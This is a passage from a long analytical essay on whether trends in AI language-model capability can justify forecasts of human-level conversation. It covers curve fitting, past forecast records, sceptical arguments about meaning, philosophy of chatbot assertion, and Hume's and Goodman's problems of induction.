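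Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a language model's ability as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, each with its own S-curve. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add, so the newer one can keep the total growing while the older one levels off. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the last model on METR's plot is Claude Mythos, from May 2026, so the plot ends just before the two forecasts separate.

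Ge and colleagues say that the data alone cannot rule out either curve, and that which one is right depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. Even a forecaster who only extends a trend line therefore has to consider causes, at least when choosing the type of curve and the years to fit.

### How published forecasts have turned out

Forecasts can also be judged by their record, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, concludes that too few have come due to tell whether forecasters' confidence is justified. Many of the best-known forecasts concern distant events. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier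 than in a survey the year before. Neither date has arrived, so neither forecast can be scored. The wording of the question can also shift such answers by ten to fifteen years.

Forecasts for the next few years are easier to check. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, one forecaster published a year-by-year story of how AI would develop up to 2026, centred on chatbots. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2022) listed what he expected over the following two years, and he later added his own verdicts on those predictions.

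| Source | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 story | The largest training run by 2024 takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Epoch AI's central estimate in June 2024 was the same | None |
| 2021 story | Public chatbots reach a certain standard by the end of 2022 | They were somewhat worse than the forecaster had expected | Too high |
| 2021 story | In 2024, letting a model write notes to itself before it answers still works poorly | OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September | Too low |
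| 2021 story | AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, in 2025 | A system from Meta finished in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 | Too low |
| 2021 story | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots by 2026 | ChatGPT alone passed this level | None |
| Gwern | Large companies are too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | They did so after ChatGPT's success | Too low |
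| Gwern | Larger image-recognition models stop falling for pictures altered to fool them | Nobody had shown this by 2025 | Too high |

The Diplomacy result is a weaker success than it looks, because the system's opponents didn't know they were playing an AI. The forecaster thought it had arrived sooner than he predicted, but in a less general form.

Gwern calls the forecast about public access his most important mistake. By his account, ChatGPT was only a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page, and nobody at OpenAI or elsewhere foresaw how popular it would become. An accurate curve for the model's skill would not have helped, because the change was in how many people used it. He does not blame himself much, since he considers such events impossible to predict. He had also forecast that at least one development would surprise everyone, and he thinks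 ChatGPT was probably it.

The 2021 story was wrong in a similar way about what chatbots would say. In it, chatbots talked freely about their feelings and desires, because users found this more interesting and companies competed for users. In 2023, its author reversed this forecast. Fewer companies controlled the best models than he had expected, and he now thought they could keep their chatbots off such subjects. How a chatbot talks about itself depends on company policy as well as technical ability, and a trend line for ability contains no information about policy.

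Experts who made no formal forecasts have also misjudged the technology. Carlini, a computer scientist, reviewed his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and found he had been "clearly and obviously wrong" about language models. He had been confident that training a model to predict the next token would never produce replies that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He also quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who was too optimistic. Minsky predicted in the 1970s that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person, including the ability to tell a joke. Turing's forecast for 2000 was also too early.

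Since 2020, more of the forecasts described here have been too low than too high. Three rows of the table, the S-curve with the early ceiling and, by a small margin, the trend line from September 2024 were too low, while two rows were too high. This pattern doesn't justify raising every new forecast. The errors aren't independent, because they all concern the same few years of rapid progress, and one surprise, such as reasoning models, can make several forecasts too low at once. The forecasters also graded some of their own work, and people are more likely to remember and republish a forecast that did well. A similar count made in 1980, after Minsky's prediction had failed, would probably have found more forecasts that were too high.

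Carlini responds by keeping his margins of error wide. In March 2025, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most intellectual work within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if they improved only in ordinary ways. He asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to name in advance an achievement that would change their minds. This advice is useful for optimists too, who could name the score and date at which they would accept that the trend had broken.

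The most impressive forecast in the 2021 story was that in 2025 developers would lose interest in making models bigger and work instead on letting them run for longer before they answered. This is close to what happened with reasoning models, although the change began about a year earlier than in the story. The author reached this forecast by writing the story one year at a time and asking at each step what would really happen next, rather than by using a curve. In the story, bigger models had become very expensive by 2023, so developers looked for other ways to improve them.

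## Arguments that more of the same cannot produce a full speaker

Carlini asks sceptics to name an achievement that would change their minds. They can do so if they believe in a limit on performance, for example that no model trained only on text will ever do arithmetic. But some critics think that a machine could pass every test of conversation and still not be a full speaker, because it would not assert anything, intend anything or be answerable for what it said. No test result would refute that claim, because it is about the machine's status.

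### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression, such as "Open the window!", and i is what a speaker might use it to do, such as get someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out what the speaker intends by it. A model trained on text is given only the expressions, so in their view it cannot learn which intents go with them.

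The best-known illustration in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns from statistics alone to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

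The octopus can probably manage small talk, which only has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because a useful answer has to connect the words to real objects.

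Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. One reply was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to place the sticks over one's head. They also asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They thought this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

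The arithmetic prediction failed the same year. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) tested GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. It got 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt, and all of them with some worked examples. It also got about 80% of three-digit additions right, although a search of its training text found fewer than 1% of those problems. The bear problem is harder to score. Current chatbots usually give sensible safety advice, but they have read far more about bears than the octopus, which had read only two people's messages.

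Bender and Koller considered the reply that a model might learn enough from more text. They rejected it because people constantly find new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies. GPT-3's arithmetic is a counterexample, since a model that has learned a procedure can answer questions it has never seen. Models can also learn something about the situation a text describes. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

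Bender and Koller could accept this result and still deny that the model understands Othello, because they don't count a network's internal representations as meanings. They concede that their conclusion would seem wrong if a model learned to translate well from separate texts in two languages, with no matching sentences, but they add that perhaps accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who responds to every success this way is no longer making a claim about how well models will perform.

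The original claim about performance is also narrower than people often suppose. It is a same-method projection about pre-training on text alone. Bender and Koller exempt models that learn from anything beyond form, such as photographs paired with text or examples labelled with the relation between two sentences. Most current chatbots have had some such training, so their successes don't refute the argument, and it doesn't imply a limit on what they can do.

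That version can still be tested. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on Java programs, without examples of their inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a new program. Researchers would have to remove the tests that programmers store with their code, since these often list inputs and correct outputs. They would also need to guard against shortcuts. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, scored well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but Niven and Kao (2019) found that its score fell to chance when they added negated versions of the questions, so that certain words no longer hinted at the answer.

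### The imitation ceiling

According to another argument, language models may come to converse as well as people, but the same trend will not take them far beyond that. A pre-trained language model improves by predicting human writing more accurately, so its progress should slow down as its output approaches the best that people write. People often expect a machine that is quickly approaching human ability to soon pass it, because human ability is not a special point on the scale. That reasoning makes sense for a chess program, which improves by winning games, but not for a model trained to predict what people write. If this is right, the rapid improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is no reason to expect a GPT model that converses far better than anyone alive.

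One reply is that a model can combine what many people know. Suppose 70% of writers would answer each question in a quiz correctly and the rest would give various wrong answers. A model that imitates them perfectly gives each answer as often as they do, so it scores 70%. The same model scores 100% if the software always picks its most probable answer. This only works where the most common answer is right, and it can't produce an answer nobody has thought of.

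Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. A web page might give a very long number followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to choose the factors and multiply them, which is easy, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the number, which may be beyond any person. The training task can therefore demand more than human ability, but training won't necessarily take a model past that level. A model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so in this case it would probably guess badly and have a slightly higher loss.

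The most important counterargument is that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely even if no one has written anything like them. In conversation, the scores usually come from people or from models of their preferences, so replies are limited by what people can recognise as good, not by what they can write. That limit is often higher, since many people who can't write a good joke can recognise one. A developer can avoid even this limit by rewarding a measured effect, such as a change of opinion.

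The persuasion experiments give each side some support. The 2024 models, most of which had learned only by imitation, were no more persuasive than people, and increasing their size helped less and less. We would expect this if imitation has a ceiling, although the 200-word limit could also explain it. The fully post-trained chatbots of 2026 did better than elite debaters, but they lost their lead over the coached debaters when held to roughly human length and speed. Even if imitation limits the quality of a model's sentences, the model may still be more persuasive than a person because it can write far more in the same time.

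A researcher could test the imitation argument by giving increasingly large models the same brief training on human-written replies. Voters would then compare the models' conversation with that of skilled people, using a rating scale with no upper limit. If the argument is right, the gains should shrink as the models approach the level of the best people, and ratings that kept climbing at the same rate well past that level would show it to be wrong.

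### LeCun and Marcus

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, accepts that chatbots are useful but doubts that the method leads much further. In 2023 he said that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its techniques, a remark that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's *ChatGPT* (2023) quotes as typical of people who dismiss the technology. An unoriginal method can keep improving, so the remark doesn't imply a limit. His current position does imply one, since he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). But that claim is about intelligence in general, and a machine could fall well short of human-level intelligence and still converse well.

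Since 2023, LeCun has presented an argument in talks that applies directly to conversation. It assumes that each token has a probability ε of taking the reply off course and that the model never recovers from a mistake. The chance that a reply of n tokens is acceptable is then (1 − ε)^n. For a 200-token reply, that chance is 13% if ε is 1% and 82% if ε is 0.1%.

The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Better models make fewer mistakes, and models that reason before answering can notice a mistake and correct it. Still, Laban's team saw models stick to their premature answers, which is something like the failure LeCun describes. The argument can be tested. If models can't recover from mistakes, the share of good replies should keep falling exponentially with length, even in the newest models.

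Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was already sceptical in 2018, when he told the *New York Times* that language systems were "still a really long way from truly understanding running prose" (quoted in Bender and Koller). He attributes their unreliability to their lack of a model of the world, and thinks that more text mostly makes them better at matching patterns. According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026), he disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra amounts to artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

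The Othello experiment counts against the strongest form of Marcus's view, that predicting sequences can never produce a model of anything. But an Othello board has 64 squares and fixed rules, and most conversations concern things that are much harder to represent. A fair test would describe an unfamiliar situation, change one detail, and check whether the chatbot works out everything that follows from the change. The Chinese dialogue about the cat and the lilies is roughly such a test, and even the best model got most of its responses on that benchmark at least partly wrong. This supports Marcus only weakly, because a model that understood the danger might still have lost track of the cat.

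Sceptics of this kind have a mixed record. Language models could do arithmetic soon after Bender and Koller ruled it out, and Carlini admits he was just as wrong about coherence. These failures are a good reason to distrust the next confident claim that some skill is impossible, but they don't show that more training will remove every remaining weakness.

### Whether a chatbot says anything

Connolly's *Conversations with Chatbots* describes a problem that would remain even if all the claimed limits on performance turned out to be false. Connolly thinks that chatbots are capable conversationalists, but that nothing in their design justifies crediting them with beliefs, intentions or knowledge. Yet the standard theories explain conversation in terms of exactly those states.

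Connolly's main example is implicature, in which a speaker communicates something without stating it. He set up a chatbot to ask what he thought of the film *The Tree of Life*, and he said he had been delighted when the credits started rolling. The chatbot replied as if it had realised that he disliked the film. But in the philosopher Paul Grice's classic theory, a hint like this depends on beliefs on both sides. The listener must presume that the speaker is being cooperative and therefore suppose that he believes the film was bad, and the speaker must believe that the listener can work this out. If the chatbot can't suppose anything, these conditions aren't met, so on Grice's theory Connolly did not hint at anything.

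When Connolly wrote, chatbots recognised implicatures more often than chance but less often than people, and he saw no reason why they wouldn't improve. Improvement adds to his problem, because it means more successful conversations that the theory can't explain.

Connolly sketches three responses without choosing between them. We could say that chatbots have states that work enough like beliefs and intentions. We could deny that they really converse. Or we could keep both of his claims and ask less of a speaker, perhaps by requiring only the "objectives" that Green and Michel discuss, which need not involve belief or consciousness. He illustrates an awkward consequence of the second response with a novelist who writes some chapters and has a chatbot write the rest. If the chatbot's words mean nothing, a reader who doesn't know this keeps switching between meaningful text and an illusion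 of it.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to remove the awkwardness while keeping the denial. He sets out three reasons that philosophers give for thinking that chatbots' output is literally meaningless:

- The words lack the right causal or social connections to the things they seem to be about.
- The machine has no intention to communicate.
- The machine is not following conventions, because following a convention requires the ability to do otherwise. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly thought that only someone who could choose to assert insincerely can assert sincerely.

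How good the output is makes no difference to any of these.

Mallory still wants to explain how people learn from chatbots. He proposes that users play a game of make-believe in which a fictional character is talking to them. The chatbot's text can work as a prop, like a banana that an actor uses to stab Caesar in a play. The audience imagines a dagger, whatever the banana's grower had in mind. Some such games also teach us about the real world. A pocket calculator doesn't know any mathematics, but we treat the marks on its screen as answers, and we can rely on them because they match the correct sums.

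On this account, improving a chatbot makes it a more convincing character. Mallory compares the simple figure in *Pac-Man* with modern video game characters, which have expressive faces and deeper motives but are no more real. He limits his claim to existing chatbots and accepts that future systems might have intentions or the right connections to the world.

Mallory's account works best when users know what they are talking to, so it explains ordinary use of ChatGPT better than the experiments in which machines do best at passing for people. Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI, so many of them can't have been knowingly playing along. Mallory accepts that someone who argues with a bot online, believing it is a person, is mistaken.

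Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject the contrast between appearance and reality that both sides of this dispute draw, whether they say that ChatGPT only seems to speak or that it really does. In their view, humans, machines and language together produce the meaning of a text, and readers find it in the text and its relations to other texts, without needing an author's intention behind it.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel disagree with Bender and Koller most clearly about what a dictionary shows. Bender and Koller repeat the point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because its definitions only lead to more Chinese words. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think this circularity is how language works, since words get their meaning from their differences from other words. They don't deny that things exist outside language, but they think we only ever refer to those things through interpretation.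 Their view easily explains why machine-written text makes sense to readers. It deals less well with the example of the person being chased by a bear, who needs advice that works on the actual bear.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also treat authorship as a practical arrangement. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, they argue that texts came to have authors in the modern era because people wanted someone to hold responsible. If an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund, then on Mallory's account the promise belongs to a fictional character, so the customer needs a real commitment from the airline. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would presumably ask who ought to answer to the customer, rather than look for a speaker behind the words. On either view, making the chatbot more fluent would not make it answerable in the airline's place.

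### When performance would be enough

If two machines gave identical replies in every conversation, but only one had whatever a theory of assertion requires, such as intentions, they would get the same score on every conversational test. No graph of those scores could distinguish them. A forecast of performance can therefore settle whether a machine will be a speaker only for someone who holds that a certain level of performance is enough to make it one.

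Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with his imitation game. Bender and Koller read him as holding that a machine can be said to think if a judge can't tell it from a person. The philosopher John Searle argued against this view in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows written rules so well that his answers to Chinese questions look like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that giving such answers doesn't require understanding.

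Bender and Koller predict that a machine without meaning will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, though they don't say that passing one would make a machine a speaker. If this prediction is right, good performance is at least evidence of meaning, and each success by a model trained only on text counts against their view that such models have none. They can reply that the test wasn't sensitive enough, but then they need to describe one that would be.

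Connolly's first response, that chatbots do something functionally like believing, usually requires more of a chatbot than Turing's view does, though the two may sound alike. Functionalists, who define a mental state by the job it does, care about what happens between the question and the answer. They could accept that one of the two imaginary machines has beliefs but deny that the other does, if the other merely looked up its replies in a gigantic table. To decide, they would need not only the machines' scores but also research into how the machines work, such as the study of the Othello model.

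Someone who follows Turing would take the projected date for a certain level of conversation as the date of the first artificial speaker in the full sense. On Mallory's view, the arrival of such a speaker depends on when, if ever, somebody builds a machine with intentions or the right connections to the world, and chatbots could improve for decades without bringing it any closer.

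## What could justify extending the trend

Even if good enough conversation would make a machine a full speaker, past scores alone give no reason to trust the projected date. The philosopher David Hume explained why in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what argument could take us from a claim about loaves we have eaten to a claim about one we haven't.

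Logic can't prove that the future will resemble the past, because there is no contradiction in nature changing its course. We can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Experience can't prove it either. Arguing that the future will resemble the past because it has before assumes the conclusion, which Hume called "going in a circle".

Hume didn't think people should stop learning from experience. His argument applies equally to tomorrow's sunrise, so it gives no special reason to doubt forecasts about chatbots. It does mean that every such forecast relies on an assumption that past scores can't prove, though a forecaster can still have better or worse reasons for making it.

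### Many rules fit the same past

Hume thought that regularities produce habits of expectation. Nelson Goodman objected in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983) that only some of them do. He told a lecture audience in 1953 that every word they had heard from him came before his final sentence, but nobody concluded that all his words would come before it.

Goodman's best-known example uses an invented word, "grue", whose definition Norton (2004) sets out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*. Something is grue if it is examined before a chosen future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two rules give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date.

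Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green", so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Goodman concluded that the difference lies in which words people have actually used to describe and predict the world. Norton replies that the two descriptions are perfectly symmetrical only in artificial cases. Ordinarily, other facts favour one of them. For instance, nothing in the chemistry of emeralds makes their colour depend on when someone looks at them.

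Forecasters face the same problem even when they use ordinary words. From 2023 to 2026, the invented company's chatbot got through 40%, 50%, 60% and then 70% of its hour-long test conversations without contradicting itself. Here are four rules that fit those scores. The third assumes that contradictions come at random at a steady rate, so a bot that averages h hours before its first contradiction gets through an hour without one with probability e^(−1/h).

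| Rule | Fit to the four scores | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share rises by 10 points a year | Exact | 80% | 90% |
| The odds of getting through an hour grow by 52% a year | Within 1 point | 78% | 84% |
| The average time before a contradiction grows by 37% a year | Within 1.5 points | 77% | 83% |
| The share is 40 + 10t − 0.5t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), with t in years after 2023 | Exact | 68% | 30% |

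The last rule looks absurd, but it fits the scores better than two of the sensible rules. We reject it because we know of no process that would make a chatbot collapse on that schedule. The straight line can't last either, because it reaches 110% in 2030. Both objections rely on facts outside the four scores, as Norton would expect.

It is harder to choose between the odds and the time before a contradiction, which measure the same ability. Goodman calls a rule non-projectible as long as a conflicting rule has as good a claim and nothing overrides either one. Extending the trend in the odds and extending the trend in the time seem to be two such rules, but the choice hardly matters here because their forecasts for 2028 differ by only about a point. Goodman's appeal to established usage helps little with measures of conversation, since most are too new to have a record of successful predictions.

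The choice of curve causes similar trouble with real data. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They gave the curve a ceiling of 80% because no model in their data had scored higher. But according to Sarma and colleagues, several leading models had passed 86% by 2024, so the ceiling was not a real limit on models' scores. The choice of years matters too, as METR's doubling times of 89 to 197 days showed.

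### The trend has held so far

A forecaster might give no reason for extending the trend except that it has held for years. Suppose a trend has the same chance of breaking every year and has now lasted six years. The table shows how likely a six-year run would be, and how likely the trend would be to continue, for different yearly chances of a break.

| Chance of a break each year | Chance of lasting the first six years | Chance of lasting one more | Chance of lasting four more |
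|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 95% | 81% |
| 10% | 53% | 90% | 66% |
| 20% | 26% | 80% | 41% |
| 30% | 12% | 70% | 24% |

Six unbroken years are more likely if breaks are rare, but they don't rule out a 30% chance of a break each year, because about one in eight trends with that risk would last six years. In every row, the trend will probably survive another year, but its chance of surviving four years ranges from 24% to 81%. The record alone therefore barely constrains a forecast that far ahead.

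The evidence also covers only the conditions under which the trend has held. Hume noticed that people trust a long run of similar cases far more than a single case, but he couldn't find the reasoning behind it. Part of the reason, for a trend, may be that a longer run usually tests it under more conditions. The capability trend continued when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and that is a stronger reason to trust it than another year without a major change would have been. Nobody has yet tested it under a long pause in training or a shortage of new text.

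Sarma and colleagues suggest comparing several trends, such as computing power, test scores and time horizons, and being more confident when they agree. This is sensible, but all three depend partly on the same companies' spending. If that spending fell, they could slow together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measurements.

### Researchers have theories of the cause

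A forecaster has a better argument if she knows why the trend exists and expects the cause to last. For language models, she needs to explain why loss follows a power law, and there are two leading theories.

Michaud and colleagues' quantization model (2023) treats a language model's knowledge as a long list of separate skills, each either learned or not. The language model learns the most frequently used skills first, and how often skills are used follows a power law. If the skill in position k on the list is used in proportion to 1/k^1.35, the skills still missing after the first n account for a share of the text proportional to 1/n^0.35. Learning ten times as many skills therefore divides the remaining avoidable loss by 10^0.35, or 2.24, as in the earlier worked example. The language model learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that its total loss falls smoothly.

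Sharma and Kaplan's data-manifold account (2020) derives the trend from the geometry of the data rather than from separate skills. Describing a piece of text takes a huge list of numbers, but real texts vary in a much smaller number of independent ways, d. In the theory, the data form a d-dimensional surface, which the model covers with patches, each a simple approximation. A model with more parameters can use more and smaller patches. Halving the width of the patches takes four times as many on a flat sheet, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. Under the theory's assumptions, avoidable loss is proportional to the fourth power of the width, and so to 1/N^(4/d), where N is the number of parameters. An exponent of 0.35 would then mean that d is about 11. This explains the exponent only if a separate measurement of d gives about the same number.

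Neither theory predicts when progress will end. In the quantization model, the loss falls until the model runs out of skills to learn, but the theory doesn't specify how many skills there are, and an analyst can't infer the number from the earlier part of the curve. If there were only a million skills, the loss would follow the same power law as if there were infinitely many, apart from a constant, until the model had learned them all. The analyst would unknowingly include that constant in her estimate of the floor, and her curve would fit perfectly until the millionth skill, when the loss would stop falling. In the data-manifold account, progress ends when the patches are as fine as the structure in the data, or when there is too little data to place them, but the theory doesn't specify how fine that structure is.

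Both theories fit the same loss curve, but they have different implications for conversation. If skills arrive one at a time, a chatbot might suddenly learn to recognise a rare kind of hint. If its representation of language only becomes more precise, it should improve at this gradually. Gundlach and colleagues think that scaling laws describe some capabilities well and that others are better modelled as sudden jumps. They suspect that most capabilities improve whenever loss falls, but they call this speculation.

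The exponent also affects forecast dates. Gundlach and colleagues calculated when a developer whose spending keeps growing would have its biggest lead in loss over a rival with a fixed budget. With their exponent of 0.155, the lead peaks a little over three years after the two start level, compared with about ten years with an older exponent of 0.057. They expect the lead to shrink eventually in both cases.

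Hume anticipated this kind of justification too. He thought that appealing to hidden causes only restates the difficulty, because we then have to ask why the cause will keep working. But identifying a cause does help the forecaster, because she can check whether developers are still adding compute and fresh text. The limits on both are easier to study than the future of conversation as a whole.

### Other technologies have kept improving

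Forecasters can also learn from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 products and technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics, milk and DNA sequencing. They dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear fall, then tested how well they could have predicted the costs of the other 53.

They used a model called a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

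y this year = y last year + μ + a random shock

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change. The shocks accumulate. If costs fall unusually fast one year, someone who fits an ordinary trend line expects them to return to the line. Someone who uses a random walk expects the old rate of progress to resume from the new, lower cost. By analogy, a breakthrough in chatbot training would raise the starting point for all later forecasts.

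For each technology, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be in some past year, estimated μ from the latest five yearly changes, and predicted costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the predictions with what had happened. This gave 6,391 back-tests. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error, measured in units of the squared typical yearly shock, should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

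where m is the number of yearly changes in the record and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead, 60 for ten years and 200 for twenty.

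The actual errors grew with the forecast's length in much this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, apparently mainly because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. At the longest ranges, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. Longer records also gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years of data. This is a reason to fit AI trends to more years, provided that AI progress is as steady as progress in these technologies.

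Applying the method to the invented chatbot gives a sense of the uncertainty. Its average time before a contradiction is now 2.8 hours and grows by 37% a year. The record contains only three yearly changes, and with so few the formula's expected squared error is infinite, so suppose that there were five with the same average. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, and their fitted line gives a typical shock of about 0.26 on the log scale for this rate of progress. There is no guarantee that conversation behaves like the cost of solar panels, but if it does, the simple version of the model gives these forecasts:

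| Years ahead | Middle forecast | Range with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 hours | 2.5 to 5.9 hours |
| 2 | 5.3 hours | 2.7 to 10 hours |
| 4 | 9.9 hours | 3.4 to 29 hours |
| 10 | 65 hours | 7.3 to 580 hours |

After four years, the range runs from only slightly above today's level to about ten times higher. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the real errors were larger than the simple formula predicts.

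Costs are also easier to compare over time than conversations. Farmer and Lafond chose costs partly for this reason, but they still had difficulty with products like televisions, whose quality improved enormously. In tests of conversation, both the product and the judges change.

The 53 technologies had also all improved, so the study provides little evidence about whether a new technology will start improving. Nuclear and solar power both appeared in the 1950s. By 2013, the cost of solar panels had fallen about 2,330-fold, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. This is less of a problem for chatbots, which have a record of improvement. But an analyst who looked through many tests of conversation and forecast only the one with the clearest rise would also be selecting for improvement.

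Trends in technology sometimes break. The cost of building coal plants, for example, fell for decades and then began rising around 1980. Farmer and Lafond report several clear breaks in their data and conclude that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They didn't model the breaks separately, so their study doesn't estimate the chance of a break in a given year. The breaks add to the size of the forecast errors. This may be more useful to a forecaster, because she doesn't have to decide whether a slow year counts as a break.

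Basing the forecast on effort instead of time helps little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on Wright's law, which relates a product's cost to the total number of units made. Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction. This is probably because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially, so total production could be predicted fairly well from the date. For the same reason, forecasts based on compute may have little advantage over forecasts based on dates as long as compute keeps growing steadily. If its growth slowed, the two methods would give different forecasts.

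### Sceptics have been wrong before

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that AI has passed every plateau predicted so far. They mention a 2022 claim that deep learning was reaching diminishing returns, and describe large gains on tests repeated with newer models. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published results, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. They accept that a plateau could still come.

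The sceptics' failed predictions, which Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, add almost nothing to the fact that the trend has lasted, because predictions that a trend will end early fail whenever the trend continues. By 1960, anyone who had predicted an earlier plateau in aircraft speeds had been wrong, yet a plateau was about to begin. A forecaster who cites both the failed predictions and the trend's persistence is counting the same evidence twice. Gusev and Bernal Neira also include a projection that hasn't failed yet, that training will use up public human text between 2026 and 2032. Most of that period is still to come.

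The sceptics' errors still show that their particular reasons were bad. For example, GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic is a reason to distrust the argument that a model can't learn to add from text alone, but it is hardly evidence against a sceptic who expects an electricity shortage to slow progress.

Selection can also make a forecaster look better than she is. Suppose that 64 people guess at random each year whether progress will be faster or slower than the trend. After six years, on average one of them will have been right every time. If people share only that person's forecasts, readers will see a perfect record produced by luck alone. Counting older forecasts would also bring in many optimists who were wrong. Analyses of older predictions found that forecasters tended to expect human-level AI in about 15 to 25 years, no matter when they were asked, though Sarma and colleagues describe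 these analyses as based on limited data.

The tests may also be a selected sample. Gusev and Bernal Neira looked for tests that researchers had repeated on later models, because a single result can't show progress. They found no later results for two earlier tests, one on reproducing machine-learning papers and one on AI research tasks. Newer models would probably do better on both. But if researchers tend to repeat tests where they expect improvement, the repeated tests will exaggerate the average gain.

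The number of independent successes is also small, because forecasts about the same few years tend to be right or wrong together. If the errors of twenty such forecasts have an average correlation of 0.5, the twenty are worth about 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent forecasts. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a similar result for AI judges, in which a panel of nine made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. Farmer and Lafond's back-tests also overlap, which they accounted for by running the same procedure on simulated data with the same overlaps. Their back-tests drew on 53 histories, and no comparable set exists for chatbots.

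### Who has to make the case

When the evidence is this thin, people on each side often say that the other has to prove its claim.

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on someone who expects the trend to continue is that she is making a specific claim about the future. A trend can slow down in many ways, while reaching 90% in 2028 requires the right growth in inputs, the right curve and no ceiling below that level. Hume likewise held that anyone who claims that reasoning leads from past cases to future ones must produce that reasoning.

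The best argument for extending the trend is that a predicted break needs a cause. Farmer and Lafond forecast each technology from its own past costs, without knowing why those costs had changed, and this worked reasonably well. A sceptic who expects a break should therefore say what makes this case different. Predicting a break without a reason is rather like saying that emeralds are grue, because both claims add an unexplained change at a certain date.

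But people can disagree about which forecast involves a change. A steady rise in test scores looks like continuity, but if it depends on compute growing fivefold a year, it also requires the 160-fold rise in spending calculated earlier, which would be a dramatic change in company budgets. A sceptic who expects budgets to grow more normally is also predicting continuity, but in spending rather than test scores. As with "all emeralds are grue", we can't treat "nothing will change" as a neutral prediction until we know which measure is supposed to stay on course.

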